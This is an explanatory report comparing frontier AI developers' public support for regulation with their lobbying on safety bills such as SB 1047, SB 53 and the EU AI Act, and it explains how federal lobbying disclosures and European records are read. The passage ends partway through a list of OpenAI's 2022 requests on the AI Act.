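# Lobbying by frontier AI developers against safety legislation: what disclosure records and leaked documents show

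## The companies, the laws at stake and the question to be tested

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the best known. Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, makes Grok. Meta and Microsoft also train models, but their other businesses are much larger and older.

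Leaders of several of these companies have said publicly that governments should regulate AI. The same companies pay people to influence that regulation, and part of that effort has gone into weakening or stopping particular bills. Outsiders can roughly compare the companies' statements with their conduct because lobbying and election spending leave records, and lawsuits and leaks have made some internal documents public. This report covers safety legislation, meaning laws that require developers of powerful AI to assess, disclose or limit the risk of serious harm. It leaves out other issues that affect these companies, such as copyright law and data-centre permits, because a company's stance on copyright, for example, is poor evidence of its views on catastrophic risk.

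Lobbying is the attempt to influence legislators and officials directly, through meetings, letters and suggested wording. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) put AI lobbying in 2025 at a record $130 million, and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both reached new highs in federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. The $130 million covers all AI lobbying, only some of which concerns safety legislation. Money also goes into elections through super PACs and dark money groups. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. A dark money group is a nonprofit that spends on politics without having to name its donors.

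### What a safety law can cost a developer

The mildest safety laws make a developer write things down and publish them. California's SB 53 is the main example, and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy in a public archive of AI laws, has the enacted text. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties fall on developers whose revenue, counted together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count:

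- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human supervision;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

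Little of this was new to the largest companies. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily. A developer now has to follow its framework and publish a justification within 30 days if it makes a material modification. Complying with a law like this costs little for a company that already does the work, and may even give it an advantage over rivals that have to write a framework for the first time.

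European law provides stronger enforcement powers. The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

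SB 1047, the California bill that came before SB 53, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before starting training, a developer would have needed a written safety and security protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely, according to the official digest on the website of CalMatters, a California news organisation. Gluck (2024) explained in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that the bill would also have imposed a form of liability on developers to prevent "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction. Liability is harder to budget for than paperwork because developers can't know in advance how much they might owe.

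The strictest laws at stake could stop a product from being released. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), relaying a Reuters report, says that in September 2026 Senate negotiators wanted a federal power to block unsafe models and a duty of care for AI companies, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. A developer whose business depends on releasing new models has more to fear from a blocked release than from most fines.

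"Supports AI safety legislation" can describe very different records. A company could back SB 53 while giving up almost nothing, and also fight SB 1047 as hard as it could.

Companies also argue that regulation would hand the lead in AI to China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) quotes a March 2025 submission in which OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and a similar submission from Google about "global AI competition". Abiri, a law professor, thinks that dropping safeguards to move faster would not produce a durable lead, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Abiri adds that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and help companies to invest.

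Someone could accept the figures and draw the opposite conclusion, since a narrow gap makes every month of delay seem more harmful to anyone who thinks the lead matters. The claim that regulation helps innovation is also weaker than it sounds because, as Abiri notes, much of the research behind it concerns environmental rules. But judging whether the companies are consistent doesn't require settling who is right. People at these companies may sincerely believe the China argument, and its usefulness to their employers doesn't show otherwise.

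### The laws and what became of them

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, reported that the bill would have set a de facto national standard in the absence of a federal law, and that the prospect of its passage set off an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. Supporters replied that the state could start with the largest models and widen the law later.

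SB 53 became law exactly one year after the veto. It also sets its threshold by computing power, so Newsom's objection to such thresholds can't have been decisive on its own. The two bills differ more in what they require, as SB 53 leaves out the shutdown capability and relies mostly on disclosure.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes that lawmakers would make later, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Hochul objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments aligned the act with California's law and gave New York's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls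 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The EU had already passed its AI Act, and the argument moved to when the rules should apply. Duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them, according to the law firm Cooley. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus then postponed the rules for many "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. It did not change the duties on general-purpose models, the National Law Review reported, so frontier developers got no delay for the part of the act aimed most directly at them.

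The American fight since 2025 has been largely about preemption, where a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. The first big attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The moratorium had been a top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

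President Trump then turned to an executive order. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the text of Executive Order 14365, criticises "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but this one told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband funds, and White House advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress. The draft was to exempt state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and the state's own use of AI. The order doesn't list laws on catastrophic risk among the exemptions, although it leaves room for others.

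The complaint about a patchwork of state laws was weaker for frontier safety than the order suggested, at least once New York had aligned its act with California's. SB 53 also lets a developer satisfy its incident-reporting rules by meeting an equivalent federal standard, if the state has designated one. But six months after the order, Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that other states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

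Congress has since sought a deal that would establish a federal safety law in exchange for limits on state laws. A House draft of June 2026 paired disclosure of catastrophic risks with a three-year ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The FRONTIER Act followed in July and is described in *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, a release from the office of Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors. According to a later release from her office, the sponsors had narrowed the bill's preemption of state law to the catastrophic-risk issues it addresses, after criticism of an earlier version. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the Senate talks were at a standstill by 29 September and that no committee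 action was possible before the November election.

| Law or proposal | What it requires | What became of it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Transparency and reporting; providers of the largest models must also manage systemic risk | In application since August 2025; the Commission can impose fines since August 2026 | National Law Review; Wilson Sonsini |
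| California SB 1047 | Safety protocol and shutdown capability before training; a form of liability | Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 | CalMatters; Newsom |
| California SB 53 | Published risk framework, a report with each new model, incident reports | Became law on 29 September 2025 | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act | Duties aligned with SB 53, with a financial regulator in charge | Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Davis Wright Tremaine |
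| Ten-year moratorium | No state regulation of AI for a decade | The Senate struck it out, 99–1, in July 2025 | Bloomberg Government |
| Executive Order 14365 | Federal lawsuits and funding conditions aimed at state AI laws | Trump issued it on 11 December 2025; states went on legislating | White House; Associated Press |
| House draft, June 2026 | Disclosure of catastrophic risks; three-year bar on state laws about model development | Sponsors released it for discussion | Law360 |
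| FRONTIER Act | Risk frameworks, independent audits, incident reports; overrides state law on the same risks | Sponsors introduced it in the House in July 2026 | Office of Lori Trahan |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models; overrides state AI laws | Talks stalled before the election | Stan; Everett and Gold |

### Public position, requested position, internal view

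Checking a company's words against its conduct on laws like these requires distinguishing three things. Its public position is what the company or its leaders say openly about regulation. Its requested position is what it asks lawmakers to do about specific legislation, in letters, meetings or draft amendments. An internal view is what identifiable people inside the company say or do about the same question when not speaking publicly on its behalf.

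The word "identifiable" matters because a company has no single internal view. Executives have to raise money and ship products. Policy staff focus on what a legislature might pass, and may oppose a clause because they expect regulators to apply it badly. Safety researchers see the test results but often know little about how a statute would work. Investors may have different aims, and some are also competitors, such as Microsoft, which holds a stake in OpenAI, and Google, which holds one in Anthropic. A leaked message from a worried researcher is good evidence of what that researcher thinks, but it is evidence about the company's decision only if the people who made the decision shared the worry or at least knew of it.

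People tend to confuse two accusations about this lobbying: that a company asks lawmakers for something other than what it tells the public it wants, and that it asks for something its own people think unsafe. Either can be true without the other. For example, a company that openly opposes all safety legislation and lobbies against it is asking for what it says it wants, even if its own researchers think that unsafe.

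A company can favour regulation and still oppose a particular bill, so opposition alone does not establish a mismatch of either kind. Newsom wrote in his veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" while rejecting the most ambitious safety bill of the day, and a year later he signed a different safety law. What a company asks for instead of a bill is much more revealing, as is its response to a version that meets its stated objections.

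SB 53 now prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban covers only statements about risk and its management, so a company does not violate it merely by praising regulation in public and lobbying against it in private.

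### Pinning down what a company said

A company's public position has to be established before anyone can test it, and quite a few accusations of hypocrisy fail at this step. The speaker's authority matters because a chief executive's prepared testimony or a signed company policy paper commits the company in a way that a researcher's social media post normally doesn't. The dates need checking too, since a conflict between a 2023 statement and a 2026 letter may show only that the company changed its position. If so, it matters whether the company ever announced the change.

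It also matters whether the statement names a rule. "We welcome regulation" is compatible with almost any request. "We support a national standard" commits a company to some kind of preemption but not to any safety rule, because the phrase is used for different policies. The executive order calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard", while Trahan describes the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent audits, as a "single, clear national standard". A company that says "Independent experts should audit every frontier model before release" has taken a position that a letter to a legislature could contradict.

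In March the chief executive of Larkfield, an invented company, tells a US Senate committee in prepared testimony that outside experts should audit every frontier model before release. In May a state senator introduces a bill requiring such audits. In June Larkfield's head of policy writes to the state committee asking it to replace the outside audit with a self-assessment. That same month a Larkfield safety researcher tells colleagues in an internal message that the company's own assessments missed a dangerous capability in its last two models. In another internal message, the head of policy writes that the state has no competent auditors.

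Larkfield's testimony conflicts with what the company requested in its letter. The two concern the same rule, are three months apart, and both came from people with authority to speak for the company. The evidence of a conflict would be much weaker if the chief executive had only welcomed "sensible regulation". It would be harder to judge if the letter had asked the state to wait for a federal audit law, because the testimony never specified which government should act.

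It is less clear whether Larkfield asked for something its own people think unsafe. One well-placed employee has evidence that self-assessment doesn't work, but the head of policy has a different reason for wanting it and may well be sincere. To get any further, an outsider would need to know who approved the letter and whether they had heard about the two missed capabilities. If the chief executive had told the Senate in March that self-assessment was good enough, Larkfield's statements would have matched its requests, but the researcher would have had just as much reason to worry.

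## Federal lobbying reports: how to read them and what they add up to

Companies and lobbying firms disclose their lobbying of the US federal government in quarterly reports, filed on form LD-2. Anyone can search these reports online, and an outsider who wants to compare a company's public position with what it asks of Congress will probably start there. The reports are good evidence of how much a company spends on lobbying and which subjects its lobbyists raise, but poor evidence of what it wants.

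The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate run the disclosure system and explain its rules in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025). They can ask for corrections, but only the U.S. Attorney for the District of Columbia can enforce the law. Someone who knowingly breaks it risks a civil fine of up to $200,000, and someone who does so corruptly risks up to five years in prison.

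### Who has to file

A person counts as a lobbyist for a client only if they make more than one "lobbying contact" and spend at least 20 percent of their working time for that client on lobbying over some three-month period. Research and preparation count towards the 20 percent if the person meant them for use in a contact. The contact has to be with a covered official, which means a member of Congress, a congressional aide, the president, White House staff, or a senior or politically appointed official in the executive branch. Most career civil servants are not covered officials.

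A company that employs a lobbyist must register if it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. A lobbying firm registers separately for each client from which it expects to earn more than $3,500 in a quarter. Those amounts have applied since January 2025 and will next change in January 2029, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Notices and Announcements* (2026).

For companies that spend millions, the 20 percent rule matters much more than the dollar thresholds. The official guidance gives the example of a lawyer who spends 15 percent of her time for a client on lobbying and meets officials, and a colleague who spends 25 percent and meets none. Neither is a lobbyist, so their firm doesn't have to register, however much the client pays. The same rule can keep a chief executive off the list of lobbyists. If the company files reports anyway, it doesn't have to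 name the executive, but it must include the cost of the executive's trip to Washington in its total. A trip to meet a senator may add only a few thousand dollars to a much larger sum.

### The form, field by field

Lobbying reports are due around the 20th of January, April, July and October. For example, one of Anthropic's lobbyists signed the company's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June 2026 on 20 July, the deadline for that quarter.

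The money field holds one figure for the whole quarter. A company gives a good-faith estimate of its lobbying expenses to the nearest $10,000, while a lobbying firm gives its income from the client. The company's figure must include staff time, overheads, all payments to outside lobbying firms, and the share of its trade-association dues that goes to lobbying.

The company also ticks a box to show which accounting method it used. Method A uses the definitions in the lobbying act, which leave out state lobbying and "grassroots" campaigns that urge the public to contact politicians. Methods B and C use definitions from tax law, which include both, and a company that chooses either method may not subtract the state and grassroots costs. Two companies' totals are strictly comparable only if they ticked the same box. Anthropic used Method A in the first quarter of 2026.

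The report then has a separate page for each general issue area, identified by a three-letter code. Anthropic filled in seven: computer industry (CPI), science (SCI), defence (DEF), health care (HCR), consumer safety (CSP), energy (ENG) and labour (LBR). The lists on its computer-industry and science pages are identical, so counting mentions of a bill across pages will give an inflated number.

On each page, the company describes the specific issues it lobbied on. It must give the number of any bill involved, but a number alone isn't enough, because many bills are long and a reader couldn't tell which part mattered to the client. The guidance's model entry gives the bill number, the title within the bill and "all provisions relating to environmental restoration". Anthropic's entries are less specific. For most bills it wrote "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence", which does little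 to identify the relevant part when the whole bill is about AI.

In the next field, filers name the bodies they contacted, and they must pick the most specific agency available. Anthropic selected the House, the Senate, the White House Office, the Commerce Department and the Treasury, then listed its seven lobbyists. The first time filers list a lobbyist for a client, they must also disclose any covered government job the lobbyist held in the previous 20 years. The remaining fields cover foreign entities with an interest in the issues, and outside organisations that pay more than $5,000 a quarter towards the lobbying and help to direct it.

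Political contributions go on a different form, LD-203, due at the end of January and July. The company and each of its lobbyists file separately. They list contributions totalling $200 or more to a federal candidate, a party committee or a politician's "leadership" committee, along with payments to inaugural committees and presidential libraries and the cost of events that honour officials. A chief executive who isn't a registered lobbyist files nothing. The form doesn't cover contributions to super PACs, so a reader has to look for those in election filings.

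### What the form leaves out

The form has no field for the position a company took. Larkfield, the invented company that told the Senate it wanted outside audits, could have lobbied Congress to strengthen or delete an audit clause, and its entry would read "provisions relating to independent audits" either way.

This gap matters most when checking whether companies ask for the same rules in private that they support in public. Henshall (2024) reported in TIME that many technology companies sounded cooperative about regulation in public but tended to ask for permissive or voluntary rules in closed-door meetings. No lobbying report could confirm or refute that account.

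A company also does not have to name the people it met, so an entry of "U.S. Senate" could mean one conversation with an aide or visits to forty senators.

Readers also can't tell from the single total how much a company spent on each subject. Congress.wiki, a site built on the filings, divides each filing's amount evenly among the issues in it. Anthropic's second-quarter report lists seven issue codes and a total of $1.97 million, so that rule would assign about $281,000 to each. Health care, with one line of description and three lobbyists, would get as much as the computer industry, with 25 lines and seven lobbyists. Any figure for what a company spent fighting or promoting federal safety legislation relies on a rule like this or a guess.

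Method A reports don't include state lobbying, except for time that state lobbyists spend on material for federal lobbying. Money that a company spent in Sacramento on SB 1047 therefore won't appear in them. They also leave out most public campaigning. In another of the official examples, a company plans a campaign that includes advertisements urging residents to contact their representatives. It must report the cost of producing the plan, but not the fees it pays to run the advertisements, which could easily be larger.

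### Which safety bills two companies named

Anthropic named 12 numbered bills in its second-quarter *Lobbying Report*, up from three in the first quarter. Going by their titles and the company's descriptions, they fall into these groups:

- chips and export controls: the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act;
- defence and intelligence: two bills on military AI and the annual intelligence authorisation;
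- jobs: the Workforce Transparency Act, the Economy of the Future Commission Act and the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act;
- children online: the GUARD Act and the KIDS Act;
- critical infrastructure: the Combat Emerging Threats to Critical Infrastructure Act.

None of these looks like a general law requiring frontier developers to assess or disclose catastrophic risk. The closest may be the AI National Security Safeguards Act, which Anthropic listed without a bill number. The company also listed "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards" and "Artificial Intelligence Oversight", either of which could cover talks about the House discussion draft on preemption. The FRONTIER Act came after the second quarter ended, so its absence from the reports for that quarter is not evidence that Anthropic ignored the bill.

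The filing is evidence of which issues had Anthropic's attention. Much of the detail concerns chips, defence and jobs, and some of it reflects the company's own problems with the government. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on the company in June, which led to its models going offline and a rush to negotiate. That alone could explain why the filing lists Commerce among the bodies contacted. The procurement entry, "Supply Chain Risk and Acceptable Use Policy", concerns Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over how the military may use its models.

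Oddly, Anthropic did not list the Defense Department among the bodies it contacted. The two may still have been talking, because conversations with most career officials, or ones that an existing contract requires, don't count as lobbying contacts. Either way, these disputes are a good reason not to treat the rise in Anthropic's spending as a measure of its effort for or against safety legislation.

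OpenAI disclosed much less. Its filing for October to December 2025, on the U.S. Senate's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026), describes its computer-industry lobbying as "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright" and lists no bill in that entry. The next quarter's list added only privacy, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group.

Filers must give a bill number whenever their lobbying concerns a bill, so either OpenAI's lobbyists worked on no particular bill under that heading or the entry doesn't follow the guidance. The filing doesn't show which. Trump issued his executive order against state AI laws in the same quarter, and those four topics don't show whether OpenAI's lobbyists discussed it.

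Reports by outside firms are sometimes more specific than the client's own. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* covers an earlier engagement and lists four bills. The closest to safety legislation is probably S.3312, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act. Another is the CREATE AI Act, which would set up a National AI Research Resource. Senator Martin Heinrich sponsored it, and one of the lobbyists, Tony Samp, had been his senior policy adviser.

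OpenAI also took a public position on that bill. *AI Lobby Expands*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported in 2024 that OpenAI supported Senate legislation on the research resource. Together with the lobbying record, the article shows both that OpenAI paid for lobbying on the subject and which side it publicly took. For S.3312, the lobbying record alone does not show which side OpenAI took.

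### What the companies spent

OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $800,000 in the first half of 2024, according to *AI Lobby Expands*. PowerMap (2026), an anonymous website, puts the total at $1.76 million for all of 2024 and $2.1 million for the first nine months of 2025. An anonymous source deserves some suspicion, but the 2025 figure is plausible. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) gives $560,000 for the first quarter of 2025, and Legis1, a lobbying data site, gives $920,000 for the third. That leaves about $620,000 for the second quarter, which falls between the other two.

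Anthropic's lobbying spending started later and grew faster. The company spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025, $1.01 million in the third, by Legis1's count, and $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Quartz (2026). For the first half of 2026, Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times article, gives $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI. Subtracting second-quarter spending leaves $1.56 million for Anthropic and $1.02 million for OpenAI in the first quarter, consistent with the rounded figures in Axios.

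Both still spend far less on lobbying than Meta, which spent $26.29 million in 2025, more than any other company, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, a DeepLearning.AI article citing Bloomberg. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) put Meta's spending at $5.9 million for the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia in the second quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia is a helpful comparison because it makes the chips that most developers use, and its business also depends on AI policy.

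The table shows federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. A dash means that the sources in the last column give no separate figure for that period.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.26 | 1.76 | 2.1 (January–September) | 1.02 | 1.20 | – | *AI Lobby Expands*; PowerMap; Revolving Door Project; Quartz |
| Anthropic | – | 0.5 (planned) | 3.1 | 1.56 | 1.97 | – | *AI Lobby Expands*; Axios; Digi.no; Quartz |
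| Google (Alphabet) | over 10 | – | 13.10 | 2.9 | 3.57 | – | Henshall; *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*; Axios; Axios |
| Meta | over 10 | – | 26.29 | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 | Henshall; *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*; Axios; Axios; Gold |
| Microsoft | over 10 | – | 9.36 | about 2.3 | 2.69 | – | Henshall; *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*; Digi.no; Axios |
| Nvidia | – | about 0.7 | 4.9 | – | under 1.97 | – | *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*; Stan |

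These totals don't reliably rank the companies' interest in AI safety, because they include lobbying on other issues. Axios reported that in the first quarter of 2026 Meta also lobbied on data privacy, encryption and children's online safety, and Microsoft on tax, digital trade and software patents. A far larger share of Anthropic's lobbying concerns AI, though much of that isn't about safety legislation either.

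xAI is harder to trace, and Axios gave no separate figure for it in its second-quarter tally. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, now owns xAI. Under the federal rules, the company that employs a lobbyist normally files the report, even if the lobbyist's work also benefits a parent or a subsidiary, although a parent can sometimes file once for the whole group. Anyone looking for xAI's lobbying therefore has to search under both names. A SpaceX total would also be weak evidence about AI, since the company has rockets and satellites to lobby for.

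### Six million dollars or seven and a half

Published totals for lobbying spending by Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026 differ. 24 Orë's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), from an Albanian news site, puts the total at almost $6 million. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the reporting arm of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, puts it at about $7.5 million. The difference, roughly $1.5 million, is more than OpenAI spent on lobbying in the second quarter.

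Double counting is an obvious possible explanation. A company with its own lobbyists must include its payments to outside firms in its total, and those firms report the same money as income. Anyone who adds up every filing in the database that mentions OpenAI will count those fees twice.

This can be tested against earlier quarters using POGO's growth rates. POGO reported a 22 percent rise from the second quarter, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. But OpenAI and Anthropic together reported $3.17 million for that quarter, and Nvidia spent less than Anthropic's $1.97 million. The companies' reports therefore can't add up to more than $5.14 million, which makes POGO's implied total about $1 million too high.

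The same thing seems to have happened a year earlier. POGO's total was nearly 60 percent higher than in the third quarter of 2025, which implies about $4.7 million for that quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $1.93 million, so Nvidia would have had to spend about $2.8 million to make up the rest. That is possible but would be unusual, since Nvidia spent $4.9 million in all of 2025.

So the excess probably doesn't come from a one-time event, such as a late correction to a filing. Fees to outside firms would recur from quarter to quarter, and the companies do pay them. OpenAI retained Miller Strategies in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project. Anthropic hired Aquia Group, whose four reports total $240,000, or about $60,000 each, according to Congress.wiki.

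Double counting is the most likely explanation for the gap, though the gap's size makes this slightly harder to accept. At $60,000 a quarter, it would take 25 contracts to produce $1.5 million, or about eight for each company. That's a lot, but some firms may charge much more than Aquia. Confirming the double counting would require the individual filings behind POGO's total.

To check whether POGO counted outside firms' fees twice, a reader can add up the expenses in the three companies' own third-quarter reports, then separately add up the income that outside firms reported from the same three clients. If the first total is almost $6 million and the second is about $1.5 million, POGO counted the fees twice. Its finding that spending rose sharply could still be right, since the same error in every quarter distorts a growth rate much less than a total.

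When a company files its own report, that report alone gives its total lobbying spending, and the outside firms' filings are useful mainly for the bills and lobbyists they list. If a company has no lobbyists of its own, those filings may be the only federal record of its lobbying.

Industry-wide totals have similar problems. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) added the first-quarter lobbying spending of 11 technology companies and their trade associations and got $20 million. Companies must already report the part of their trade association dues that goes to lobbying, so that total probably counts some money twice.

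The record $130 million for AI lobbying in 2025 is the amount Washington lobbyists received for AI-related work, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, so adding it to the companies' totals would count some fees twice. Much of it also has little to do with frontier developers. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* found that more than 3,500 lobbyists reported AI work at least once in 2025, only 30 percent of them for software and services companies. The rest worked for industries such as health care, finance and defence.

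### Antitrust, a new subject in late 2026

Gold reported that by October 2026 AI developers were also lobbying on antitrust. This appears to be new for at least Anthropic, which had not mentioned antitrust in its second-quarter report.

AI developers might lobby on antitrust for safety reasons, because US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that limit competition. If three frontier developers agreed to hold back their next models until each had finished certain tests, a court could treat this as rivals agreeing to restrict supply, even if all three were sincerely worried about the risks. Companies that wanted such an agreement would therefore have good reason to ask Congress for an exemption, or to ask the enforcement agencies for an assurance that they wouldn't sue. Critics could reasonably worry that the exemption might also protect a deal to keep out new competitors.

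But a developer might raise antitrust for purely commercial reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with Google and Microsoft, which own large cloud businesses and can build their AI into products that billions of people already use. A smaller rival might want tougher enforcement against them, and any of these companies might want to discourage an investigation of its own deals.

The issue codes don't help much in telling these apart, because the official list groups labour, antitrust and workplace issues under LBR. Anthropic used that code in the second quarter for three bills about jobs. It is better to search the descriptions for "antitrust" and then look for a letter, testimony or draft amendment in which the company says what it wants changed.

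## European records: what OpenAI and others asked for on the AI Act

European records sometimes show what a company wanted, which US lobbying reports leave out. On 24 September 2025 OpenAI met with the office of Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief. According to meeting notes quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns EU Antitrust Watchdogs of Big Tech's Data Dominance* (2025), OpenAI complained of "difficulties" in competing with "entrenched companies" and urged regulators to stop large platforms from locking in their customers.

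### Registers, meeting lists and document requests

The EU's Transparency Register is a public database where organisations that lobby EU institutions declare their interests and their yearly lobbying costs, usually as a range. Apple, for example, declared between €3.5 million and €3.75 million for 2021, according to MacRumors' *Apple Now Spends Over $8 Million Lobbying the EU Annually* (2025). As in the US, the figure covers lobbying on every subject.

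The register is also less reliable than the American system. Registration is not legally mandatory and there are no effective sanctions, as Daniel Freund (2026), a member of the European Parliament, complains. Large companies mostly register anyway, because senior Commission officials are supposed to meet only registered lobbyists. *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), a study by LobbyControl, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined 189 organisations that declared €1 million or more and found at least 16 whose figures seemed implausibly high.

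Senior Commission officials and members of the Parliament also publish lists of their meetings with lobbyists. *Who really has the EU's ear?* (Kergueno, 2026) introduces Integrity Watch, a free tool for searching this data. The lists are useful mainly for counting meetings. A Financial Times analysis, summarised in Swedish in *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026), counted 302 meetings for Google since the 2024 European elections. The newspaper called its numbers estimates because it had found errors and gaps in the lists. It also found about 29,000 meetings between members of the Parliament and organisations that weren't on the register.

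To learn what a company said at a meeting, an outsider usually has to file an access-to-documents request, a legal request for records that a public body holds. EU institutions have 15 working days to answer and can take another 15 in exceptional cases. An applicant whose request is refused can ask for a review, which has the same time limits, and then go to the EU courts or the European Ombudsman. Institutions often miss the deadlines, so a contested request can take many months.

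Officials may black out commercial secrets and personal data, such as the names of junior staff. They can also withhold material if releasing it would seriously undermine a decision they haven't yet made. Lobbying papers are therefore hardest to get while a law is still under negotiation, when they would be most useful to the lobbyists' opponents.

National registers are also useful. Ireland's lists individual contacts, and Lobbying.ie's *OpenAI Ireland Ltd. (OpenAI)* gives the dates of two virtual meetings and identifies the officials OpenAI lobbied. Germany's contains position papers, which come closest to showing what a company asked for among the records anyone can read without filing a document request.

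### OpenAI's white paper of September 2022

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023) explains that the proposal defined these systems by their context of use, such as immigration, critical infrastructure or education. Language models have no single context of use, and by 2022 lawmakers were drafting amendments to cover them.

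Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time in June 2022. Perrigo obtained the Commission's record of the meeting through access requests and reported on it for TIME in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). According to the record, OpenAI worried that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. A Commission source told Perrigo that the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

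Three months later OpenAI sent a seven-page white paper to officials at the Commission and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote of the language model that preceded ChatGPT, while conceding that customers could put it to high-risk uses. The company asked for four main changes:

- **Misuse.** One draft exempted providers of general-purpose systems that ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI wanted to delete that exception. Providers would instead have to assess the possibility of misuse periodically and take reasonable measures against it.
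- **Generated content.** A draft in the Parliament classed systems as high-risk if they produced text that could pass for human writing, or realistic fake audio or video of people. OpenAI wanted to drop this and rely on the act's labelling rules.
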